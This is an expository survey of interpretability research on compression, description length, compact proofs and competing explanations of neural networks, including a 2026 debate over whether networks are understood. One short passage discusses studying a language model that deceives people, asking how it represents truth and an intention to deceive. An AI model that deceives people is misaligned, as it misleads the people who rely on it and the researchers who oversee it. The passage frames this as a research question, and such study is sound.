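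The figures show how the requirements grow, not how many units a real model needs, because the ignored constants can be large. For a million features with ten active, the random directions used in the proof need about 22,000 units to guarantee an error of at most 0.5 in each reading. This guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the interference adds up, but in practice some of it would usually cancel out.

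Garg and colleagues also show that the direction in which a network stores a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it, and that the two can be almost at right angles. The phrase "the direction of a feature" is then ambiguous, and researchers may need one direction to detect a feature and another to change it.

These results make the weak claim more plausible by showing that a layer has room for far more linearly readable features than it has units, though they do not show that trained models use this room. They also show precisely why counting bits is not enough. Specifying which ten of a million features are active takes about 178 bits, however the next layer reads them. By the formulas, a layer of 500 units might have ample room for that information and still be too small for the next layer to read every feature in one step.

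### Features that take up little room

Researchers also call individual features "strong" or "weak". A strongly represented feature accounts for much of the variation in a network's activations, and a weakly represented one accounts for little, regardless of how important either is to the output. This distinction differs from the one between the strong and weak claims about features, since a network could store both kinds of feature as directions.

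Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, designed an experiment in which two features mattered equally. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on new lists.

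The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the last layer before the output each feature could explain. The easy feature explained far more than the hard one. When they plotted the activations along the two directions with the most variation, they saw two clusters that separated the inputs by the easy answer and showed almost nothing about the hard one. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network computed a single simple feature.

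The order of learning partly explains the gap. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variation kept growing while they learned the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. They suggest that the rest arises because there are many ways to compute a hard feature. A network can divide the computation among several intermediate patterns, none of which matches the final answer. *Representation biases* (2025) explains that this spreads the feature's variation thinly over many dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of task and training method reversed them. Features also tended to be represented more strongly if they were common in the training data or if a transformer had to output them earlier.

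Suppose the easy feature in such a network moves the activations to +3 or −3 along one direction, and the hard feature moves them to +1 or −1 along another. Each feature is equally likely to be yes or no. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the variation. A summary that keeps only the first direction preserves that 90% but loses the hard answer completely. Each feature carries 1 bit, so the summary has lost half the information.

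The days of the week are a real example. Engels and colleagues usually found the circle in the second and third directions of variation in the autoencoder's reconstructions, because the first measured only the feature's intensity. Changing a day's position on the circle usually affected the model's answers more than replacing the five directions with the most variation.

This is a bigger problem for some measures of compression than for others. Exact mutual information scores the easy and hard features equally. The soft-entropy estimator depends on the directions of activations, so it would give a weakly represented feature a low score. Sparse autoencoders are trained to minimize squared error, which rises only a little when they leave such a feature out. A lossy compressor can avoid the problem by checking the network's output. The method for measuring grokking networks did this by rejecting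 any simplification that changed the loss too much.

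## Judging explanations by their length, 2024 to 2026

Defenders of compression have a good reply to the charge that they ignore how a network represents things and computes with them. They can compress the explanation of the network as well as its data. The best explanation would be the one that takes the fewest bits to state while matching the network closely enough. The bit count would also determine the right level of description, because an explanation at the wrong level would be either too long or too inaccurate.

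### Dennett's real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the idea behind this reply in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He proposed that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a list of every element, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. His examples include pictures of black and white bars with different amounts of random noise.

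Suppose such a picture has 900 dots. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. We could instead describe the regular bars, which takes a few dozen bits, and then correct the dots that the noise changed. The table shows how many bits those corrections take with an ideal code.

| Share of dots changed by noise | Bits for the corrections |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

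With 10% noise, describing the bars still saves nearly half the bits. With 50% noise, it saves nothing, and no pattern is left.

Levels of description differ in how much accuracy they give up for brevity. Dennett's best-known case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Certain groups of five cells, called gliders, move diagonally across the grid. A cell-by-cell description predicts everything exactly but needs an enormous amount of calculation. Someone who tracks only gliders can immediately predict that one will be 250 cells away after 1,000 steps, but will be wrong if the glider hits something on the way. Dennett thought that people can reasonably differ over how much error to accept for a given saving in calculation.

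The same choice arises with the network that adds modulo 113 by rotating around circles. A list of its roughly 227,000 weights is exact but extremely long. An account of the circles and their frequencies is much shorter and gets nearly everything right. "It adds two numbers modulo 113" is shorter still. If an explanation only had to match the network's answers, this last one would be the best, because the answers are practically perfect and need no corrections. But this explanation leaves out the algorithm. The reply therefore works only if explanations must also match something inside the network, and researchers have tried several ways to require that.

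### Choosing the size of a dictionary

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, required explanations to match the activations. They used description length to choose between sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend who will accept a fixed amount of error. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, lists the directions in use and their strengths. If *k* of the *D* directions are in use and each strength takes *B* bits, the list takes at most about

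*k* × (*B* + log2 *D*) bits.

An autoencoder for GPT-2 used 65 of its 25,000 directions per token. Each direction takes 14.6 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, so the total is 65 × (14.6 + 7), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary could instead have an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and each message would name one entry. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but its formula gives about 2,000. The autoencoder has the shortest messages with either figure, though the comparison favours it because only the autoencoder loses some of the variation.

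These figures leave out the dictionary, which for the autoencoder has 25,000 × 768 numbers, or about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Sending the autoencoder's shorter messages instead of the activations themselves saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens, which is very little text for a language model.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different sizes on the MNIST digits and compared those with equal error. The widest ones, which used very few directions at a time, learned entries that looked like whole digits from the training set. The narrowest learned small fragments and dots. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these in width and learned strokes, which can be combined into many digits and which a person would probably choose too.

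Ordinary training encourages autoencoders to add separate entries for combinations of features. Minimizing description length favors these entries only when they shorten the description. Suppose two features are each active 10% of the time. A dictionary can have two entries, one for each feature, or three entries, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The table gives the average number of bits needed to say which entries are active.

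| Dictionary | Features independent | Features active together 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Two entries | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Three entries | 0.95 | 0.60 |

The three-entry dictionary always uses fewer directions on average, so selecting for sparsity alone would favor it in both cases. Selecting for the shortest description favors it only when the two features usually occur together and the combination merits its own entry.

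This doesn't fully solve the problem that Smith raised with coloured shapes. With 100 equally common colours and 100 equally common shapes, coding each entry separately takes 16.2 bits per picture for the 200 simple features and 14.7 bits for the 10,000 combinations. The combinations' only disadvantage is their larger dictionary, and its extra length becomes negligible with enough pictures.

Besides brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each feature separately and add up the results. Without that requirement, the shortest code might mix the features so thoroughly that nobody could interpret any of them.

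### Splitting up the weights

A perfect description of the activations would still leave out the calculation that produces them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore tried to describe the weights. Their method treats all of a network's weights as one long list and rewrites it as a sum of several lists of the same length, called components. It trains the components to meet three requirements:

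- Faithfulness: the components add up to the original weights.
- Minimality: each input needs as few components as possible.
- Simplicity: each component involves as few patterns of weights, in as few layers, as possible.

The patterns are like those DeMoss and colleagues used to simplify tables of weights. To use as few components as possible for each input, the method estimates how much each one affects the output, keeps the few with the largest effect, and trains them to reproduce the network's output without the rest.

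Suppose weights in several layers of a network together store the fact that the sky is blue. Braun and colleagues expect that a single component could hold the whole fact. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs that require the fact. A neuron-by-neuron description would be just as accurate, but it would be longer and would not show that these weights belong together.

Braun and colleagues note that different weights can produce the same behaviour, so requiring the components to add up to the network's own weights is a stricter test than requiring them to give the same outputs. In some cases they also trained the selected components to reproduce the network's internal activations, because minimising length didn't by itself rule out components that reached the same outputs by a different computation.

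Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they knew in advance. One stored features in superposition, one computed more functions than it had units, and one spread its computations over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms with small errors in all three. This is encouraging evidence that searching for a short description can find a network's real parts, but the test networks had neat, separate parts. The method also needed a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings, and they had not yet scaled it beyond small networks.

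### Proofs that get shorter

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it helps prove something about the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each transformer has a single attention head, which gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. With 3, 17, 40 and 41 as input, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and most of the rest to 40.

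The researchers wrote 102 kinds of computer-assisted proof, each guaranteeing a minimum accuracy. They measured a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. A proof may use an explanation to skip cases, but must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. The table gives average results for four of the proofs. The researchers use unexplained dimensions to measure how much about the network a proof treats as unknown.

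| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Use the division into parts | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |

Trying all 16.8 million possible inputs gives the best guarantee and requires no understanding of the network. Dividing the network into its parts makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers it much more, because the explanation that the network attends and copies is only approximately true. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seem to require and provide more understanding, and that explanations closer to the real mechanism give better guarantees.

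Proof length, unlike code length, distinguishes explaining how a network works from running it on every input. Both approaches lead to nearly the same statement about the network's accuracy, but the proofs differ enormously in length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

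The main obstacle is noise. If 100 small errors, each of size 1 in a random direction, add up inside a network, they will usually partly cancel and leave a total of about 10, but a proof that doesn't show how they combine can only guarantee a total of at most 100. Gross and colleagues found that such errors can build up across a network's parts until the guarantee is useless, even if they do little harm in practice. A poor guarantee may therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove the remaining noise is harmless.

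### Boxes, wires and bits

Each of these methods counts something different. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper from May 2026, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues propose a common definition. They describe a network as a diagram of boxes connected by wires, and separate the diagram from the functions the boxes carry out. An interpretation gives each box an explanation in human terms, which must agree with what someone would conclude from the box's behaviour.

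A faithful explanation must contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct what each box does, within a chosen error. Calling a box "a mathematical function" is accurate but fails this test. The researchers hold the network's overall function fixed and look for the diagram with the shortest explanation. They compare the function with Marr's computational level and the diagram with his algorithmic level, so their version of compression explicitly includes the algorithmic level, which critics say compression leaves out.

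The length they minimise has three parts:

length = bits for the diagram + bits for the function in each box + bits for relating those functions to human concepts

They prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest statement of the explanation, so lowering the total lowers the bound. They also state when a more compact diagram gives a shorter total. The bits it saves on the diagram and functions must at least equal any extra bits needed to relate the functions to human concepts. This condition follows almost directly from the definition, but it shows that a more compact network can be harder to explain.

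One worked example uses a network that takes 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its colour. The explanation's length is 8 bits for every number plus 16 bits for every box or wire, excluding the bits needed to relate anything to human concepts.

| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Numbers | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Several boxes, with the animal and colour paths entangled | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
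| Several boxes, with separate paths | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest diagram is also the clearest, because it separates animals from colours. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments on trained networks. It also allows looser versions in which the new diagram has to match the network's overall function, but individual parts of the original need not correspond to anything in it. In those versions, a short diagram could describe a different algorithm from the one the network uses.

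### Length depends on the language

The choice of 16 bits for each box or wire is arbitrary. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact figures matter less than the resulting order of the diagrams, but that order can change too. At 100 bits per box or wire, the single box takes 2,348 bits and the diagram with separate paths takes 2,500. The single box is the shortest whenever each box or wire takes more than about 75 bits. The diagram with separate paths is still shorter than the entangled one, because it has fewer boxes, wires and numbers.

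The ranking of the two Python programs for modular addition by length depended on the language in the same way. Explanations are short, so the choice of language can easily change which one is shortest.

A smaller vocabulary doesn't help either. In *Why We Care About Understanding*, the philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann give an example from logic. A single operation, "not both", written ↑, can replace "and", "or", "not" and "if". But "A or B" then becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B), and longer statements soon become unreadable. This notation is poorly suited to everyday reasoning, although the fact that one operation is enough is a real discovery for someone who studies logic. Which description is better depends on what it is used for.

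Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's length depends on the reader. They suggest using a code that gives short descriptions to whatever people find easy to understand, which might include sparse or hierarchical structures. They prove that a more compact diagram always gives a shorter explanation under such a code. But designing the code requires knowing what people find easy to understand, and a description-length score can't provide that knowledge.

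### Many explanations for one network

Even with a fixed language, several explanations may fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three units each, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A person could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

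The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that each gave every answer correctly without the rest of it. On average, they could label the units of each circuit with logical operations in about 536 ways that fitted the activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's steps when they changed the activations. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

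As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation. Part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The networks also had far more capacity than such simple tasks need. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four operations. Large language models use their weights for a huge number of tasks, so they might allow fewer explanations. Nobody has shown this, and as Méloux and colleagues point out,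 anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should explain why.

Preferring the shortest explanation would remove many candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that it would leave only one, and in their experiments simplicity could not single out an explanation. They also ask whether a single extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different algorithm. This seems a weak reason, especially if a slightly different way of counting would reverse the ranking. They suggest stricter tests of cause and effect, or accepting several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the network.

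### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In response to this result, Sun and Toneva try to answer an easier question in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (March 2026). They ask whether two networks use the same algorithm, without saying what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other.

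Their test makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the task, then checks whether two variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks do. Activations count as similar if a linear formula can convert one set into the other. The score is 0 if variants of the same network are always more alike, and close to 1 if the test can't distinguish the two families of variants.

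To check the test, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two use counting. They made 100 transformers for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm scored high. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, while comparisons between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The test can therefore detect degrees of similarity between algorithms that the networks' answers would hardly reveal.

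Sun and Toneva also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task and Pythia models share another. Scores averaged 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. However, two Pythia models scored unexpectedly high with certain GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

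Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower limits on how different two interpretations can be, given how similar the networks' activations are. The upper limit becomes less informative when an interpretation is vague enough to fit many different networks. They call the spread of those networks "interpretive compression", though it is not a number of bits. At one extreme, an interpretation that only lists inputs and outputs fits every network with those answers, while at the other, a complete wiring diagram fits only the network it describes. Researchers therefore still have to choose a level of description before they can ask whether two networks are doing the same thing.

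### Kepler and the stenographer

Some thinkers go further than treating a short explanation as a good sign of understanding, and equate understanding with compression. In the words of the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, "comprehension is compression". The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended a more careful version in 2018. As Queloz and Beckmann summarise it, a person understands something to the extent that they have a representation, and a way of using it, that together produce useful information about that thing from a shorter description.

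Queloz and Beckmann disagree in a draft from September 2026. Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations of the planets to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's tables by rewriting them in shorthand, but only Kepler learned something new about the planets. Shorthand relies on regularities in the notation, so it wouldn't have helped the stenographer predict where Venus would be next month.

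Their own view is that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related. A person can use this model to make predictions, and doesn't need to separately store what they can predict. Compression is therefore a result of understanding rather than the same thing, and they call it understanding's "representational shadow". Even a program that makes .zip files has picked up some structure, they argue, because it finds repeated strings and common symbols, so the useful question about any compressor is which structure it has found.

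Wilkenfeld or Chaitin could reply that the stenographer just compresses less well. If the shorthand halves the length of every entry, ten more years of observations would take half the space they would otherwise need. Kepler's laws predict most of each new position, so only small deviations need recording. Over enough new observations, Kepler's method produces a much shorter record. Queloz and Beckmann's own formula for a good model includes the bits needed for future data, so length can distinguish the two cases on their account too.

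But the reply doesn't show that compression and understanding are the same. Length shows that Kepler's method is better, but someone still has to examine the method to learn that it involves ellipses. Two other methods might save the same number of bits by using different regularities, just as two networks can add modulo 59 equally well by different steps.

### What the network understands and what we understand of it

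Queloz and Beckmann's formula gives weight to the simplicity of the model as well as to its predictions:

bits for future data, given the model + λ × bits for the model

The number λ determines how much simplicity matters. Queloz and Beckmann argue that people favour simple models partly because they have to show others that they understand something and teach it to them. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to develop what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. They cite David Freeborn's *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, from April 2026, which argues that deep learning systems have a fractured understanding, meaning that they understand something, but not in the unified form that people look for in a science.

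Gauderis and colleagues discuss a more hopeful conjecture, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that performs well. If so, compressing a network while keeping what matters to its performance should reveal mechanisms that make sense to us. Neither paper tests its prediction. The circles that networks use for modular addition fit the more hopeful conjecture, but many parts of even small language models remain unexplained, which fits the idea of opaque understanding.

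The two formulas for description length have similar terms that refer to different things. In Queloz and Beckmann's formula, applied to a network, the model is the network's own representation of something else, such as addition or the planets. Gauderis and colleagues' formula concerns our explanation of the network. Either description can be short when the other is long. A network that has memorised the table of sums has no compact representation of addition, but we can explain in a sentence that it looks up stored answers. Chinchilla compresses Wikipedia very well, but nobody has a short explanation of how.

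## The 2026 dispute over whether units, goals and data are enough

The makers of a large language model know what arithmetic each unit does, what objective they trained the model on and, roughly, what text they used, but nobody has a short explanation of how the model works. Some researchers think knowing these things already amounts to understanding the model, or is the best understanding we can expect for now. Others think it leaves out the part that most needs explaining.

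### A recipe instead of a description

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave a cautious version of the first view. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can learn what every line does. After training, the network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights and the arithmetic done with them.

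Lillicrap and Kording explain the difference by how far each thing can be compressed. Three rules are enough to never lose at tic-tac-toe, although there are 255,168 possible games. People have long tried to capture Go in instruction books, mostly without success. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the rules for playing Go well have a heavy tail, meaning that after you learn any small number of them, the rest still matter a great deal. They expect a system that is good at many things to be even harder to compress, because much of its knowledge is arbitrary. For example, balloons are usually rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. These facts don't follow from any general principle, so a network has to store them.

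Lillicrap and Kording recommend understanding networks through their architecture, loss function and learning rule. These fit into a few equations, and anyone who knows them can build a new network or predict what a change might do. Everything else comes from the data, and nobody can usefully explain a million photographs to another person. They think neuroscientists should likewise study how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

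The example of Go is weaker than it looks. A short program could play perfect Go by trying every continuation to the end and picking the best move, but it would never finish. A way to play well quickly may need a long description. The number of possible cases is also a poor guide to the length of a rule, since there are infinitely many sums but the method for adding fits on a page. The facts about balloons are a better argument, but a network might use one simple procedure to look up thousands of arbitrary facts, just as alphabetical order, which takes one sentence to explain, is enough to find any entry in a long encyclopedia.

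Lillicrap and Kording doubt that brains can be described at a middle level, as some neuroscientists hope, in the way that temperature and pressure summarise the motion of countless atoms in a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose all trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

Lillicrap and Kording don't rule out success with artificial networks. They imagine an "intermediate language" in which a programmer could write a strong Go player without training it. Researchers arguably have such a language for the network that adds modulo 113, because someone who knows about its circles could work out suitable weights by hand, but nobody can do this for a language model. Lillicrap and Kording also think it possible that no one will ever understand a network trained on a complex task, or that only a future superhuman AI will.

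### Known parts, known purpose, stored data

In May 2026, Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel of Radboud University went further in a preprint, *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They object to the idea that networks are mysterious. In philosophy, mysterianism is the view that people cannot understand the human mind. Guest and colleagues consider it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to say the same of machines that people have built.

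Their case rests on what a network's builders already know. The builders know its structure because they designed it, and they know its purpose and the mathematical function they asked it to approximate, which maps the inputs to the target outputs.

Guest and colleagues compare neural networks with logistic regression, an old statistical method that could, for example, estimate a student's chance of passing an exam from hours of study and sleep. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. A unit in a neural network does basically the same calculation. If we understand one unit, they ask, why would we stop understanding when there are hundreds or thousands? They describe networks as "turbo-charged statistical models" that can provide only correlations.

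They also compare networks with databases, arguing that both hold data and neither understands the world the data describe. The interesting part of a digitised library is its contents, whatever paper or search software the library uses. On this view, the part of a network we don't understand is the data it stores in compressed form.

Guest and colleagues also reject the idea that a system must be mysterious because it surprises us. They say that all computational systems behave in ways we cannot predict or control, and that experts understand them anyway. They are right that unpredictable behaviour alone doesn't show a lack of understanding. Physicists completely know the equations of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, but its motion is practically impossible to predict for long because tiny differences at the start quickly grow.

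They think that people who call networks mysterious use the word "understanding" without any technical meaning, in order to sell artificial intelligence.

### The level in the middle

Alon Zakai, a software engineer at Google with a doctorate in neural computation, replied in June 2026 with a post on his personal blog, *We Don't Understand Neural Networks at the Algorithmic Level*. He agrees that we know what networks are for and what arithmetic they do, which are the top and bottom of Marr's three levels. He says we don't know the middle level, which covers the algorithm and the representations.

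One of his examples is an app that estimates the carbohydrates and vitamins in a meal, which could matter a lot to someone with diabetes. The user knows the app's purpose, and engineers know how the phone runs it. But someone could know both without knowing whether the app uses a table that experts have checked, or whether it allows for nutrients that block the absorption of others. Two apps with the same purpose, running on the same phone, could therefore give different advice.

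Zakai accepts part of the charge about marketing. A chief executive who says that nobody understands the company's product may want to raise its value, and enthusiasts may use the gap in our knowledge to suggest that networks are conscious. He calls the inference to consciousness unsound, but its premise could still be true, and so could a statement that a company profits from. The charge also fits some of its targets poorly. One phrase that Guest and colleagues criticise, about "powerful digital minds" that even their creators can't understand, comes from a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their largest models.

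In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges answers the argument that we must understand neural networks because we built them. Engineers normally take apart other people's products to find out how they work, but they have to do this with their own neural networks because gradient descent set the weights. Gyges gives the example of a chatbot that writes a poem about bees in a requested metre. The training data explain why it can write about bees and poems, but nobody could work out from the training code which poem it will write.

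Knowing what a network is for is also harder than both sides assume. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, Zhonghao He and colleagues apply Marr's levels to a language model that deceives people:

- At the computational level, researchers would ask what counts as deception in a model, what role it plays in the model's behaviour as a whole, and what determines whether the model lies.
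- At the level of algorithm and representation, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines the two to produce an answer.
- At the level of implementation, they would ask which layers, attention heads and units do this.

He and colleagues observe that most research has addressed implementation, some has started on algorithms, and the computational level "remains relatively underexplored". Nobody trains a language model with the stated aim of deceiving people, so knowing its training objective isn't enough to answer computational-level questions about what it does.

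They also mention a small worm, *C. elegans*. Researchers have mapped all its neurons and connections, but the map alone wasn't enough to explain how the worm behaves. This is some evidence that knowing the parts is not enough, although the comparison is limited because the map doesn't give the strength of each connection, whereas researchers can read every weight of an artificial network.

### One unit and many

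Zakai answers the comparison with logistic regression by pointing out that a group of units can do things that a single unit can't. A simple example is detecting that exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose that a unit says yes when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero, where each input *x* is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. It would have to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, it must say no, so *b* < 0.
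- With only the first on, it must say yes, so *w*₁ + *b* > 0.
- With only the second on, it must say yes, so *w*₂ + *b* > 0.
- With both on, it must say no, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* < 0.

Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the two for "no" gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

Three units can compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The first computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, and the second computes *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1, with ReLU turning negative results into zero. The third subtracts twice the second result from the first. This gives 0 if both inputs are off, 1 if exactly one is on, and 2 − 2 = 0 if both are on.

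A rule assigns yes or no to every combination of inputs. With two inputs, there are 16 possible rules, and a single unit can represent all but two of them. The share it can represent shrinks quickly as the number of inputs grows.

| Inputs | Possible rules | Rules a single unit can carry out | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 3% |
| 5 | 4.3 billion | 94,572 | 0.002% |

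A two-layer network with enough units can carry out any rule in the table. Someone who understands the unit perfectly still doesn't know which of the 4.3 billion possible rules a particular network with five inputs follows.

Guest and colleagues can accept all of this. Anyone who understands a unit can check the three-unit network line by line, so a network can be powerful without being hard to understand. Zakai grants that, in a way, knowing how one billiard ball moves is enough to understand a whole game of pool. But physicists who already had equations for individual particles still learned more about large collections of them from statistical mechanics. This is close to the gas analogy that Lillicrap and Kording distrust. Zakai uses it only to claim that there is more to learn, whereas the neuroscientists hope that the extra knowledge will also be compact.

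### What networks can compute and what they do compute

Zakai also relies on two mathematical results about what networks can do. The first, universal approximation, is that a large enough network can match any continuous function as closely as we like. The second is that networks are Turing complete, meaning they can carry out any algorithm a computer can, given enough size, memory and time. A transformer must run repeatedly to do this, because a single pass has a fixed number of steps. Reasoning models do something similar when they write intermediate text and read it back.

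He acknowledges that this is true only in principle. A particular network may be too small for a given algorithm, and nobody knows whether training can produce every algorithm that a network could implement.

Universal approximation has a further weakness as an argument against the database view. Furman points out that the networks in the standard proofs are effectively lookup tables. For arbitrary smooth functions, the number of parameters needed to keep the error below ε grows at least as fast as

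ε^(−*d*/*r*),

where *d* is the number of inputs and *r* measures how smooth the function is. If ε is 0.1 and *r* is 1, the formula gives 100,000 parameters for five inputs and 10 billion for ten, ignoring constant factors. For a picture with a million pixels, it gives a 1 followed by a million zeros. A theorem about networks that store answers at such a cost fits the comparison with databases at least as well as it fits Zakai's view.

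A machine can be Turing complete and still be understood. Engineers understand laptops, which can run any program that fits in their memory, but they can't tell from the processor's design which program is running. The two results therefore show that knowing the units isn't enough to identify the algorithm, but not that training produces anything more interesting than a store of examples.

Better evidence comes from trained networks. Zakai cites chess networks that play well after training on far more games than they could memorise. He also gave a language model a passage from a fantasy story in which a soldier shouts at a man called Crevyzik to run. The model summarised it correctly, although the name was probably not in its training data. It may have parsed the sentence and treated the name as a variable, but Zakai says that researchers don't know the details and still dispute how general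 such abilities are. They do know the procedure in a simpler case, the induction head, which can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

The network that adds modulo 113 is the clearest test. It learned to answer nearly all the sums missing from its training data, which a database containing only the training examples could not do. If "housing data" means storing examples, this network does more than that.

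### Data or algorithm?

A defender of the database view could answer that the circles in this network are a compressed form of the sums. Zakai agrees that they can be described this way. He thinks the two sides are talking about the same thing, because large amounts of data have to be compressed and this can be done in many ways. Larger networks often play better chess after training on the same games, so the games alone don't determine how a network compresses them. Chiang's example of a calculator, which compresses a file of sums by working out the rules of arithmetic, illustrates the same point.

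In another of Zakai's examples, a network scores a chess position by adding up the values of the pieces, with 3 points for a knight and 5 for a rook. This algorithm is also drastic lossy compression, because positions with the same pieces get the same score wherever the pieces stand. The rule also determines how the network will score positions it has never seen. Someone who knew the network's games but not this rule would not realise that the network ignores a king in danger.

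He also imagines a database of chess positions and their results. If someone asks about a position that isn't in the database, the program secretly looks two moves ahead and bases its answer on what it finds. The user can't tell whether an answer came from a record or from the search. Experts don't have this problem with ordinary databases, because people designed and documented the query language. The main flaw in comparing a trained network to a database is that nobody designed the way the network answers queries.

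The comparison still works well for some questions. Whether a model knows the capital of a small country or the facts about balloons depends mostly on its training text. But networks that store the same facts can use different procedures, and the data don't determine which one a network uses.

### Learning as a search for short programs

In January 2026, Zach Furman proposed that deep learning works because it searches for short programs that explain the data, a hypothesis that would bring the two views together. He describes the idea as already common among researchers. It goes back to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which gives more weight to shorter programs. If training approximates that ideal, a network that compresses well does so because it contains an algorithm, and research on compression and research on algorithms are about the same thing.

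Furman uses "program" to mean a calculation built from simple steps that each use only a few inputs. In the broader sense, any function that a computer can calculate has some program, so his claim would be true of everything. A lookup table doesn't count as a program in his sense, because it uses the whole input at once. A table of sums and the algorithm with circles give the same answers, but he wants to treat them as different. His claim is therefore about how networks work inside, and it could be wrong.

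Besides modular addition, he draws on work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In 2020, they traced the connections between its layers. A unit that responds to dog heads receives strong input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. Another unit recognises cars from their windows, wheels and bodies. The network reuses its simplest parts, such as edge detectors, to recognise many objects. A year earlier, Lillicrap and Kording had written that nobody could say how such a network recognises a cat or a dog, and Olah and colleagues gave part of the answer.

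The hypothesis would also explain why the same network can generalise from real labels but only memorise random ones, since only real labels follow patterns that a short program can capture. It might also explain why a simple linear formula can often convert the activations of one image network into those of another with a different design. If few short programs fit the data, different networks should end up with similar ones.

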